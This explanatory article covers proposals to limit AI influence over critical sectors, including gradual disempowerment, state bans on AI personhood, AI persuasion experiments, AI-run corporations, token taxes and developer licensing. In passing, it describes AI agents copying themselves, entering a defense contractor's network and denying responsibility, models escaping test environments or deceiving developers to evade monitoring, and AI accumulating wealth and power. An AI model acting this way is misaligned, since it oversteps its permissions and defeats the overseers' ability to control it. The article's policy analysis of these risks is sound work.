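# Limits on AI influence over critical sectors and public decisions

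## What AI influence is and what the proposed limits would do

AI influence is the share of consequential outcomes determined by AI outputs or actions rather than by human judgment. Limits on it are rules that restrict how far AI systems may shape politics, the economy and essential services. Some proposals would reserve certain decisions for people, and others would bar AI systems from owning property or holding public office. Some would make developers get government permission before they build or release a powerful model, or have them train their models in different ways so that the models do not all fail together. Others would require democratic consent before a major new use of AI begins.

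That definition covers more than machines acting alone. If a loan officer approves whatever a scoring program recommends, the program determines the outcome even though a person signs the form. But a minister who asks a chatbot for arguments, checks them and rejects most of them is still making the decision. This distinction is hard to measure, and researchers are still calling for metrics to track the share of outcomes that AI determines across a government or an economy.

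Most of the proposals focus on critical sectors, meaning services whose failure endangers life or public order, such as power, finance, health care, courts and defense. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan et al., 2023) suggests a limit for nearly the same sectors. The law could forbid the use of systems above a certain threshold of agency, roughly the capacity to pursue goals without step-by-step direction, in energy, the military, finance, health care and criminal justice.

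### How influence grows without a takeover

The most ordinary way for AI to gain influence is for people to delegate decisions to it. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario that begins with a financial firm whose AI trading system beats human traders and a politician whose AI advisers help win elections. These early adopters succeed, so their rivals copy them. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI, and the share price falls because the AI had the better business strategy. Nobody in this scenario gives up control on purpose, and each step makes sense to the person who takes it.

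Armed forces have begun to give AI influence over military decisions. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe contractors' software that automatically assigns tasks to drones and proposes "kill chains", the sequences of steps from finding a target to striking it. The US Department of Defense's plan for joint command and control relies on AI to organize incoming information and speed up the commander's decisions. One of the plan's priorities is to bring nuclear command and communications into the same structure. Under this plan, a commander still makes the decisions, but uses information that software has already sorted.

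Delegation turns into dependence when the institution can no longer take the task back. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) compares delegation to AI with representative democracy. Citizens hand lawmaking to representatives and remain in control as long as journalism, courts, schools and opposition parties enable them to understand, criticize and replace those representatives. Delegation to AI is tolerable on similar terms, if some people can build the systems, others can interpret them, the people affected can challenge them, and institutions can revise them. These capacities can decay even while every decision looks fine. A tax office might issue accurate assessments for ten years and end up with no employees who can explain how an assessment is made.

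Dependence gets worse under monoculture, the reliance of many institutions on the same AI model or on models that behave alike. A bank that distrusts its supplier can normally switch, but switching achieves little if every rival product makes the same mistakes. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists dependence among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He rates society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse and the political influence of AI companies as reversible, and says each aggravates the other. These ratings are his judgment and are not derived from data, but the difference matters for timing because a legislature can recover from a lobbying defeat more easily than a hospital system can rebuild a workforce.

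AI systems can also gain influence through persuasion and money. People act on what AI systems tell them, even when there is no lie or organized campaign. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots in practice, describes a scenario in which teams of people and AI systems produce work that departs from the values of all-human teams, yet win in the market because they are faster or more capable. Economically and culturally important work would then drift away from what people value without anyone choosing this. AI systems can also trade, pay and invest on behalf of owners who never look at the individual transactions. The law treats the proceeds as the owner's, but that would change if AI systems acquired legal personhood, the ability to own property, make contracts and sue in one's own name.

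### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) combines these routes into a single argument. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as institutions stop depending on human work, judgment and consent, without a sudden AI takeover. The paper starts from the premise that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests tolerably well, and that two kinds of control keep them that way.

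People exercise explicit control when they vote governments out or stop buying from companies they dislike. Implicit control exists even without a constitution to provide for it, because institutions cannot run without people. A state that depends on taxes from wages, and on soldiers and clerks to carry out its orders, has a reason to keep its population healthy, educated and more or less willing, whatever its rulers think of democracy.

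AI can weaken both implicit and explicit control. Implicit control weakens first because it depends entirely on human labor and thought being hard to replace. Once a state draws most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits, it has much less reason to care whether citizens feel represented. Explicit control weakens more slowly. People can still vote, but officials may no longer understand the systems that run public services well enough to change them, and consumers who have lost their wages have less spending to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI can also widen existing gaps, because an institution that pursues a slightly wrong goal does more damage when it pursues that goal more effectively.

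Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who noticed the problem could not count on using one institution to rescue another, for example by passing laws to protect jobs, because the pressures spread across institutions. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend part of the gain on shaping policy and public opinion, which lets them replace more. Governments and firms that hold back lose ground to those that do not. Because none of this requires an AI system to disobey, Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each system follow its operator's intentions would not be enough to prevent the problem.

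Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) gives a tighter version of the argument about dependence. He argues that human deliberation starts to look like a drawback once it competes with algorithms for speed. Institutions respond by delegating more, people lose the ability to do the work, and without that ability they cannot contest what the systems do. At that point, on his account, the loss is irreversible. Each step is plausible, but he reasons about the steps without measuring how strong any of them is, as does most of this literature.

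Critics have disputed the argument on two points, the first of which is ownership. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic accepts that wages would vanish but points out that people own the capital, so the income would go to them. Even if AI systems earned wages, copying would drive those wages down toward the cost of running the computers, and governments could tax the rest. The result would be extreme inequality, which the critic considers a serious danger, but a few people would remain firmly in charge. The critic guesses that scenarios in which well-aligned AI nonetheless disempowers everyone are ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, a skeptic asked how exactly shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and what would stop a politician from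 winning office on a promise to halt the process. One of the paper's co-authors replied that serious disempowerment could occur without the skeptic's assumptions fully failing, but expected the assumption that AIs have no rights to fail first.

The disagreement affects which limits to choose. If the more likely outcome is a small group of owners and officials with obedient AI systems, a rule that "a person must decide" would do little good, because people would already be making the decisions.

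Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different criticism. In these scenarios, feedback always makes matters worse and society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful resistance, which he thinks is historically implausible. People organize, strike, boycott and legislate. He is right that the scenarios give this too little room. But the limits that follow are a form of such resistance, and although societies usually push back, they may not do so in time, which is why the ratings of reversibility matter.

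### The remedies, and what they can replace

Kulveit and colleagues propose four groups of remedies but admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. The first group would track human and AI influence in the economy, culture and politics, with agreed warning signs. The second would prevent excessive AI influence directly through regulation, progressive taxes on AI revenue and cultural norms that favor human agency. Regulation could require human oversight of critical decisions, limit AI autonomy in particular domains and restrict AI ownership of assets or participation in markets. The third would strengthen human control through more robust democratic processes, AI systems that people can understand, and AI delegates that represent a person's interests while remaining competitive. The fourth is a research program, which they call ecosystem alignment, on keeping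 whole networks of people, institutions and AI systems in line with human values.

Most of these remedies strengthen explicit control or try to rebuild implicit control by statute. Statutes are a weaker substitute because a government can repeal a law requiring it to employ people, whereas it had to bargain with workers when it needed them. The tax could pay for human participation and spread the gains, but it would also make the government depend on AI profits for revenue, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to loosen the tie between states and citizens. Much would depend on who controls the money once the state has collected it.

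### If institutions do not serve people now

The argument starts from the premise that large institutions are roughly aligned with human interests. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that AI threatens whatever alignment exists, not that these institutions are just. 80,000 Hours defends the premise by arguing that humanity has grown more numerous, richer and longer-lived despite wars and pollution.

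Many people find this too generous. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) makes the bluntest objection, arguing that democratic oversight already does nothing to reverse the inequalities that private economic power produces, so expecting it to restrain AI companies too is "simply delusional". *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* treats disempowerment as a present condition with two familiar forms, in which either a few people hold most of the power, as under an authoritarian regime, or everyone is stuck in an arrangement that no participant wanted. Some data supports the complaint. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that when a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organized interests, the majority generally lost. Other scholars dispute how to interpret that result.

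Even if the objection is correct, the diagnosis still holds, because it requires only the weaker claim that dependence on people restrains institutions somewhat.

Even a regime that does not care about its citizens needs enough of them fed and working, and it would treat them worse if it did not need them.

The objection is stronger against the remedies. A law that reserves decisions for people leaves them with those who hold office now and protects whatever bias they have. The same legislatures and agencies that failed to check private power would have to write and enforce the limits. The objection also undermines the advice in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* to wait and deal with problems as they emerge, since waiting works only if institutions can recognize and correct those problems. The same critic argues that people are selfish and often incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions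 to AI could be a grave mistake if the AI were truly aligned. Most advocates of limits reject that conclusion, but the objection lends it some support. The argument grows stronger the worse the human record is, although it depends on a degree of alignment that someone would first have to demonstrate.

### The tools

Licenses have the longest history outside AI of the tools below. A license is government permission that a person or company must have before starting an activity, and the government can attach conditions to it, suspend it or revoke it. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) used air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as precedents. They distinguished a license to deploy a model widely from a license to develop one. A development license could require a company to secure the model against theft and assess risks before each new training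 run. These rules would apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes a cap on autonomy. Regulators would measure how much agency a system has and forbid its further development or deployment if it exceeds a set limit.

| Tool | Channel it acts on | Who must comply | What would count as a breach |
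|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved decisions and sectors | Delegation | Agencies, courts, hospitals and companies that use AI | An AI output takes effect although no authorized person decided the case |
| Cap on autonomy | Delegation | Developers and operators | A system above the agency ceiling runs in a sector closed to it |
| Bars on property, office and campaigning | Money and persuasion | Banks, registries, election officials and operators | An AI system holds assets in its own name, takes office or campaigns where the law forbids it |
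| Developer license | All channels, at their source | Frontier developers | A company trains or releases a model without a license, or violates its conditions |
| Different training regimes (data, objectives, methods and feedback) | Dependence, through monoculture | Developers and the institutions that buy from them | Systems that must differ share a training regime, or one model exceeds its permitted share of a sector |
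| Democratic consent | Delegation and dependence | Public bodies and companies that plan a major use | Use begins without approval, exceeds its terms or continues after it expires |

Some breaches would be easier for an inspector to find than others. A property registry would show whether an AI system is listed as an owner, and the release of an unlicensed model is a public event. A cap on autonomy can't be enforced until there is an agreed measure of agency. Rules that reserve decisions for humans are harder still to police, because an official who approves every AI recommendation within seconds leaves the same signature on the file as one who spends an hour on the case.

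## The case for barring AI from property, public office and campaigning

Under current US law an AI system has no rights or duties, so whatever it earns belongs to its owner. Some lawmakers and researchers want to write this into statute before courts or companies change it. Their strongest argument is that a system able to own assets, sign contracts and trade in markets could keep accumulating wealth by reinvesting its earnings, since it never retires or leaves an estate to heirs. It could then spend that wealth on computing power, employees and political campaigns. Public office would give it direct authority, and mass persuasion could put sympathetic people in office.

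AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) opposes a broad ban but concedes that a powerful AI could use the right to own property or control companies to gather wealth and political power at everyone else's expense, though a sufficiently powerful one might manage this without legal status. Copying makes the problem worse, because if each copy of an agent counted as a person with a vote, a single company could create its own voters.

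### Four routes to property

Legal personhood is the most direct route. A legislature could grant it, but so could judges, who arguably make law in the US common-law system. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, expects pressure for AI personhood to come through analogy to business corporations, because courts already recognize some corporate rights. Writing for the Institute for Family Studies, he notes that free-speech defenses in chatbot lawsuits already imply something very close to AI personhood.

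A company with no human members would give an AI system most of the same powers without any new law. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that US company law may already allow this. A founder registers a limited liability company (LLC) and writes an operating agreement that binds it to follow a particular program's decisions. The founder then transfers the program and some money to the company and resigns as its only member. This leaves a legal person that can own property and sue, with software in charge and no human owner. Many LLC statutes dissolve a company that goes too long without members, and scholars disagree about whether a founder can write the operating agreement to avoid this. Many states also let LLCs keep their owners' names off the public record, so an outsider might not notice that the last owner had left.

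An AI agent can hold digital assets without any legal status, because anyone who has the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it. A court might rule that the money belongs to the agent's developer, or to nobody, but the agent could meanwhile rent servers and pay freelancers. In practice, the exchanges and suppliers that do business with the agent are the check on its spending.

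A human nominee opens the account, signs the lease or runs for office, and then follows the AI system's instructions. The paperwork is accurate. The problem is the same as with the loan officer who approves every recommendation, except that the nominee agreed in advance to comply.

A ban on AI personhood would still leave AI systems indirect ways to gain influence. Landymore reports in *Ohio Seeks to Ban Human-AI Marriage* that Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced, would also stop AI systems from owning or controlling real estate, intellectual property or financial accounts, and from serving as company managers, directors or officers.

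| Route | Ban on AI personhood alone | Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Legal personhood | Closed | Closed |
| Company with no human members | Open, because the company is the legal person | Largely closed, if regulators can discover who runs the company |
| Agent holding digital assets | Open in practice | Closed for financial accounts; unclear for a wallet that no bank or exchange holds |
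| Human nominee | Open | Open unless someone can prove that the AI system controls the account |

### The state bans

Legislators in twelve states have introduced bills of this kind since 2022, and four states have enacted them: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. Tennessee's bill passed by votes of 93 to 2 and 26 to 6, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy, and became law in April. It excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software and computer hardware from the meaning of "person" in the state code. Tennessee also recognizes decentralized autonomous organizations, which members govern partly through software, and that form remains available because "person" still includes companies.

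Oklahoma's House passed House Bill 3546 by 94 to 2 in March 2026. A committee had recommended the bill by April 20, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026), but it was not among the four enacted bans that AI Frontiers counted on September 1. Bills in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri were pending at the end of June. A Wisconsin bill would have barred AI systems from marrying or holding any other legal right.

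The sponsors hardly mention accumulation in their reasons for the bans. *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), an Oklahoma Voice story published by Public Radio Tulsa, reports the argument of the bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, that AI should have no more rights than a hammer and that a company whose self-driving car crashes should not be able to blame the software. Ohio's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, worries about AI systems acquiring a spouse's power of attorney, and he also invokes the belief that only humans bear God's image. Idaho's law was mainly a response to environmentalism and animal rights, and it covers AI alongside animals and inanimate objects. Washington's bill followed a local vote to give a river legal rights. Legislators who were thinking about rivers had little reason to consider memberless companies or crypto wallets, which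 helps explain why most of the bans leave those routes open.

According to AI Frontiers, the bans mainly stop judges from recognizing AI personhood, the path that Ehrett fears. But *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a survey of the bills, argues that a blanket ban does not make companies more accountable, because courts can already hold several parties responsible for one harm.

In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Tony Rost objects that these laws are permanent. None has a sunset clause, which would end the ban on a set date unless legislators renewed it. Yet in a survey, 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. Rost suggests a ten-year sunset, or a mandatory review if a scientific body finds that the evidence has changed. The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged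 Utah's law on separation-of-powers grounds, and the case was pending in June.

Rost's proposed sunset clause suits bills that declare AI systems non-conscious. It suits the accumulation argument less well, because an AI system could accumulate assets whether or not it was conscious. The clause would also force a renewal vote when AI wealth, if some had built up despite the ban, might already influence the legislature. AI Frontiers suggests narrower bans, for example on AI voting or on AI access to bank accounts and the stock market. These would address the danger more directly than a definition of "person" does, because they restrict what a system can control.

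### Candidates and ministers

The Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites attempts in Wyoming and abroad to run AI systems for office. In Wyoming, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne in 2024 and promised to let a chatbot make the decisions. In Britain the same year, the businessman Steve Endacott stood for Parliament as "AI Steve" and won 179 votes. Both men lost. A ban on AI personhood would not have kept either off the ballot, because each candidate was a human who was free to take advice from any source.

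Albania went further in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as a "minister" for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. The presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so a human was still legally accountable for it. How often officials overrule the system when they award contracts matters more than its title.

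### Persuasion without office

An AI system can affect an election without holding office. The best evidence on how well AI persuades comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which first appeared in June 2026. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities ran four preregistered experiments, in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 typed conversations.

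In the three experiments on political attitudes, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then chatted with either an AI system or a human persuader without being told which. Afterwards they rated the proposal again, and the researchers compared the change with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political. The best human persuaders could win £1,000. The debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, chose the topics and got about eight paid hours to research them.

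| Human persuaders | Shift toward the assigned position, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1, against AI in the same experiment |

The coaching let debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters' improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

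The AI systems lost their lead only when the researchers held them to roughly human length and speed, at which point they did exactly as well as the coached debaters. An ordinary AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Under these limits, the AI made 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across groups, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was telling them falsehoods.

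In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new donation. The participants were paid volunteers who gave a stranger a median of 14 minutes of attention, which few voters would give a campaign. The study did not test speech, conversations between friends, or votes for candidates. It shows a real advantage per conversation, but not how much that advantage would affect an election.

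Existing rules address a different problem. In February 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the law on robocalls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent. Weeks earlier, New Hampshire voters had received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden told them not to vote in the primary, and the commission later fined the consultant responsible $6 million. Many US states restrict deceptive AI-made election material or require labels on it, although a federal judge struck down two California laws in 2025, one on free-speech grounds. In the European Union, sponsors must declare that an advertisement is political, and publishers must label it and disclose who paid.

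None of this would prevent a campaign from running typed conversations like those in the experiment. Labels may not help much either, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect. Their results suggest capping the length and speed of campaign chatbots' replies instead. A cap would remove the advantage measured in each conversation but not the advantage of scale, because software can hold thousands of conversations at once, however slowly it replies.

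A complete ban would have drawbacks too. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. They also describe how power could shift to the companies that supply the models, even if every campaign had equal access, because those companies decide which positions their models will produce arguments for. A personhood law would not address this, because the rule would have to bind campaigns and suppliers, which are already legal persons.

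### The case for AI-run corporations

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose almost the reverse of a ban. They imagine someone who asks an AI assistant to speed up a home internet connection. The assistant creates seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies, and one of these agents routes traffic through a defense contractor's network. By the time investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist and the others deny responsibility. A court cannot hold anyone liable until it knows which system acted and for whom.

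Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that AI systems run and identifiable humans own. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The owner would register it publicly and give a managing AI system a secure digital key. The manager could give other agents limited permissions, such as to spend up to $100, and every bank or supplier would check an agent's permission before dealing with it. Each action would leave a signed record leading back to the A-corp and its owner.

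A victim could then sue the A-corp and collect from its assets. The owners would normally lose no more than their stake, though, as with ordinary companies, courts could sometimes reach their personal wealth. Arbel and colleagues would eventually make registration compulsory for AI agents that take significant actions in public, and would penalize businesses that deal with unregistered ones. This would restrict memberless companies and anonymous wallets more than a personhood ban does, because an agent without a registered human owner would struggle to find trading partners.

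The harder part of the proposal is to influence AI agents directly through legal incentives, because Arbel and colleagues expect humans to lose track of what their agents do. An AI system needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal. If it runs a company that would lose both in a lawsuit, it has a reason to avoid causing harm and to keep unreliable agents away from the company's keys. Badly managed A-corps would go bankrupt, and the survivors would behave like coherent organizations that respond to fines.

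That incentive works only if the agents gain something from the assets. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an owner might take all the profits and wind up the company. They suggest that owners of a successful A-corp might instead pay their AI systems "salaries", meaning permission to use some of its assets for the systems' own goals. AI systems would then have the independent resources that advocates of a bar want to deny them, and competition would favor the systems best at keeping and increasing those resources. A legislature could avoid much of this by adopting the registry, the named owners and a minimum level of capital without the salaries. This would make owners easier to find and sue, but it would do less to influence an agent that no human supervises.

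Arbel and colleagues answer the disempowerment objection by arguing that automation will produce large returns with or without A-corps, and that without them the money may go to the few companies that own the technology. A government could tax A-corps and redistribute the proceeds, perhaps with less economic damage than taxing people, who may work less when they keep less of their pay. Voters could also still forbid AI in critical sectors, tie an A-corp's permitted size to its record, or require variety in how developers train models.

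The comparison is fair, since a personhood ban does nothing about companies that grow rich by owning AI. But the reply works only if voters can still impose these limits after A-corps have become wealthy. Kulveit and colleagues expect that ability to weaken as the state needs less human work. A ban passed now would not face opposition from an established A-corp industry, and neither would conditions that a legislature wrote into A-corp law from the start.

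### Token taxes and who the state depends on

Redistribution needs a tax that governments can collect. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models at the point of sale. Models process text in small pieces called tokens, and many providers charge by the token. With a 10 percent tax, a provider would owe 10 cents on each dollar it bills for tokens. The tax would apply to final consumption, not to AI services that one business sells to another. Each country would collect the tax on AI used within its borders, so countries without their own data centers or AI companies would still receive revenue.

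Providers might underreport, so the companies that rent out computing power would check the token counts from outside. If that failed, they would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort they would inspect the system itself. Taxing people who run models on their own hardware remains an unsolved problem, because they may have no bill to tax.

The argument for acting starts from public finance. Irwin and colleagues use a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood in which the most a government can raise from taxes on labor, as a share of national output, is (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)). Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks in response to tax. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is about 46 percent of output when 40 percent of income goes to capital, and less than 10 percent when 90 percent does.

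Irwin and colleagues connect this to political responsiveness by pointing to rentier states, which live on income from natural resources and need little from their citizens. Their examples are Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, where they say most citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. The Saudi case suggests a more precise version of the argument, because the state spends heavily on its citizens but gives them very little say in government. Norway, by contrast, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

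A token tax could turn a government into a rentier living off AI revenue. The exemption for business sales offers some protection, because the government would collect revenue only when people bought AI services, and so would want them to have money to spend. But it could give them cash and still ignore how they voted. Irwin and colleagues want legislatures to pass the tax before governments lose their reasons to look after citizens, and Norway's history supports that timing. Voters have more power to decide who controls the revenue while the state still needs their work.

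## The case for licensing developers by their safety record

Bans on AI systems owning property or holding public office apply once a system is in use, while a license applies earlier, to the company that builds it. Under track-record licensing, a government grants, widens or withdraws a developer's license according to its past incidents, disclosures and compliance. A company gains more freedom to release new models if it reports and fixes its failures, and loses that freedom if it hides them.

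The argument starts from the limits of inspection, since no agency could check more than a tiny share of a popular model's uses in hospitals, banks, schools and homes. The developer knows far more because it has the test results, the usage logs and engineers who understand where the model fails, but it also has commercial reasons to keep that knowledge to itself. If its license depends on its safety record, it has a reason to look for failures and act on them even when no inspector is present.

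Fines are a weaker incentive than suspension. Suppose a developer would gain $50 million by releasing a model before finishing the tests it had promised, and regulators would discover this one time in ten. A fine would deter the developer only if it exceeded $500 million. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from July, would fine a developer that broke its own published safety framework at most $1 million a day for each violation, so a single violation would have to last 500 days to reach $500 million. Suspending a model that earns $250 million a month would cost the developer that much in two months.

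A company that could lose $500 million over an incident has a strong motive to hide it, and the regulator depends on the company for much of its information. A licensing scheme therefore has to punish concealment much more severely than the failures a company admits.

### What a government can license

A government could license AI companies and so decide who may be in the business. It could license each large training run, before anyone knows what the model will be able to do, or the release of the finished model. It could also license the data centers that supply the computing power, or the independent assessors who check a developer's systems. A safety record fits most naturally with a company license, because a company's managers and working habits usually outlast any one model. But the record could also determine how easily the company gets permission for its next training run or release.

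Smith (2024), a policy analyst at RAND, argues in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that licensing only a model's release would come too late to prevent some dangers. For example, a competing country could steal a model from a poorly secured data center during training. Under the fuller system Smith describes, Microsoft, for example, would need a license for the data center, and OpenAI would need one license to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. The regulator could require security measures and test results at each step.

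Smith also concedes that the science of testing AI models is at an early stage, and that leading developers still discover new abilities and safety problems after release. This strengthens the case for a license that can be changed in response to what happens after release, rather than a single approval beforehand.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, brought the idea to the US Congress in May 2023, when he proposed an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the license. Anderljung and colleagues described their development and deployment licenses two months later, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in a bipartisan framework that autumn. By May 2025 Altman had changed his position, and he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

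*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, from the campaign group ControlAI, keeps the idea but divides it into tiers. It would require a training license for any model that takes more than 10^25 computing operations to train, and a compute license for data centers and cloud providers that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second. At that speed, a training run of 10^25 operations would take over three years, so the compute license would cover many facilities too small for frontier work. The proposal would also require an application license for each purpose and sector in which someone planned to use a licensed model. A board of experts could order dangerous models shut down.

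Under ControlAI's proposal, a training license would depend on the company's plan for managing risk, and an application license on the intended use. Neither would depend on how well the company had carried out its previous plans.

### How a track-record scheme could work

The scheme below is hypothetical. Some parts come from bills and official recommendations, which are named, and the rest, including the numbers in the table, is illustrative.

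A developer's safety record would start with incidents. The FRONTIER Act lists four kinds that a licensing system could use: unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Under the bill, developers would have 72 hours to report an incident to the Commerce Department. The record would also include the results of the yearly compliance audit the bill requires, the findings of outside assessors, and the repairs the developer made in response.

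A record made up only of a company's own reports would reward it for not reporting incidents, so assessors, customers and employees could add entries too. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's advisers want to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which would make such entries more likely. A company whose models do a hundred times as much work will probably have more minor incidents even if its models are safer, so the regulator would have to compare minor incidents per unit of use. Each severe incident would count, whatever the company's size.

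A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as an AI agent breaking out of its test environment but reaching no one else's computers before engineers shut it down. If the developer reported the event within 48 hours (the deadline California's advisers recommend for critical incidents), explained the cause and fixed it by an agreed date, the near miss would not count against it. A second failure with the same cause would count, because it would show the repair had not worked. A near miss that the regulator learned about from someone else would count as heavily as an incident that hurt people.

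Suppose one developer reports six near misses in a year and fixes the cause of each. Another reports none, but an assessor finds two in its logs. The first developer keeps its standing, and the second faces a suspension hearing. Ranking them by number of incidents alone would have put the second developer ahead.

| Standing | How a developer gets it | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional | It is new, or is returning from a suspension | Train and release models with separate approval for each, to a limited number of users, with an assessor on site |
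| Standard | It completes two years of assessments without an unresolved serious finding | Release a model once a licensed assessor approves it; the regulator must also approve any large rise in capability |
| Extended | It completes three more years and reports incidents promptly | Release close variants of an approved model automatically |
| Restricted | It conceals an incident, misses a repair deadline or repeats a serious failure | Continue existing services, but train and release nothing new |

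Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would be assessed at least every six months, or at least four times in two years. ControlAI proposes automatic approval for any application that closely resembles an existing license and adds no significant capability. Even a developer with an excellent safety record would still need to have each new model tested for dangerous capabilities, since good conduct with one model may be little evidence of how safe the next will be.

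The regulator could halt a model in an emergency regardless of the developer's record. Otherwise, suspending a license would depend on the developer's conduct, such as hiding an incident, misleading an assessor or refusing access to records. If a developer promptly reported an accident that it could not reasonably have foreseen, the regulator might restrict that model but would not suspend the license. It would also freeze new releases before interrupting existing services, because hospitals and banks may rely on them. Suspension would have little effect on a model whose weights anyone can already download.

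The regulator should treat a newcomer's lack of a record as neither good nor bad. The newcomer would start with provisional standing, a risk plan like the one ControlAI's training license requires, and insurance or a bond to pay for damage. Most small companies would need no license. The FRONTIER Act reserves most of its duties for developers that have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years, and a licensing scheme could use the same thresholds.

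A company with a bad record might try to start again under another name. The FRONTIER Act would make privately held developers disclose everyone who owns 5 percent or more of the company, or has owned that much in the past five years. In the hypothetical scheme, the record would follow those owners, the senior managers and the models. Anyone who bought a suspended company's models would also take on its restrictions.

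The FRONTIER Act's procedure for emergency orders is a good starting point for appeals. A developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. Suspension for a poor record is less urgent, so the hearing would come first. A tribunal outside the agency would decide the case. Developers could also contest an entry as soon as it went on the record, since a misclassified incident could delay their move to a higher standing years later.

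### What current laws and bills require

None of the measures in the table would make a developer's right to operate depend on its safety record, and most would not require permission at all.

| Measure | Permission to train or release | Registration, disclosure or audit | Power to halt a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, enacted 2025 | No | Published safety framework and incident reports | No |
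| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, both enacted | No | Similar disclosure and reporting; New York also requires registration | No |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405, enacted 2026 | No | Voluntary assessments; a registry and standards for auditors | No |
| FRONTIER Act, in the US House | No, but a yearly filing is compulsory | Registration, public reports, audits and, for the largest developers, licensed assessors | Yes, by order of the Commerce Secretary, with court review afterwards |
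| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | No | Testing, public reports and registered evaluators | Yes, if a judge agrees first |
| California's recommendations, November 18, 2026 | No general license | Compulsory independent testing by licensed assessors | Yes, by order of state officials, with court review afterwards |

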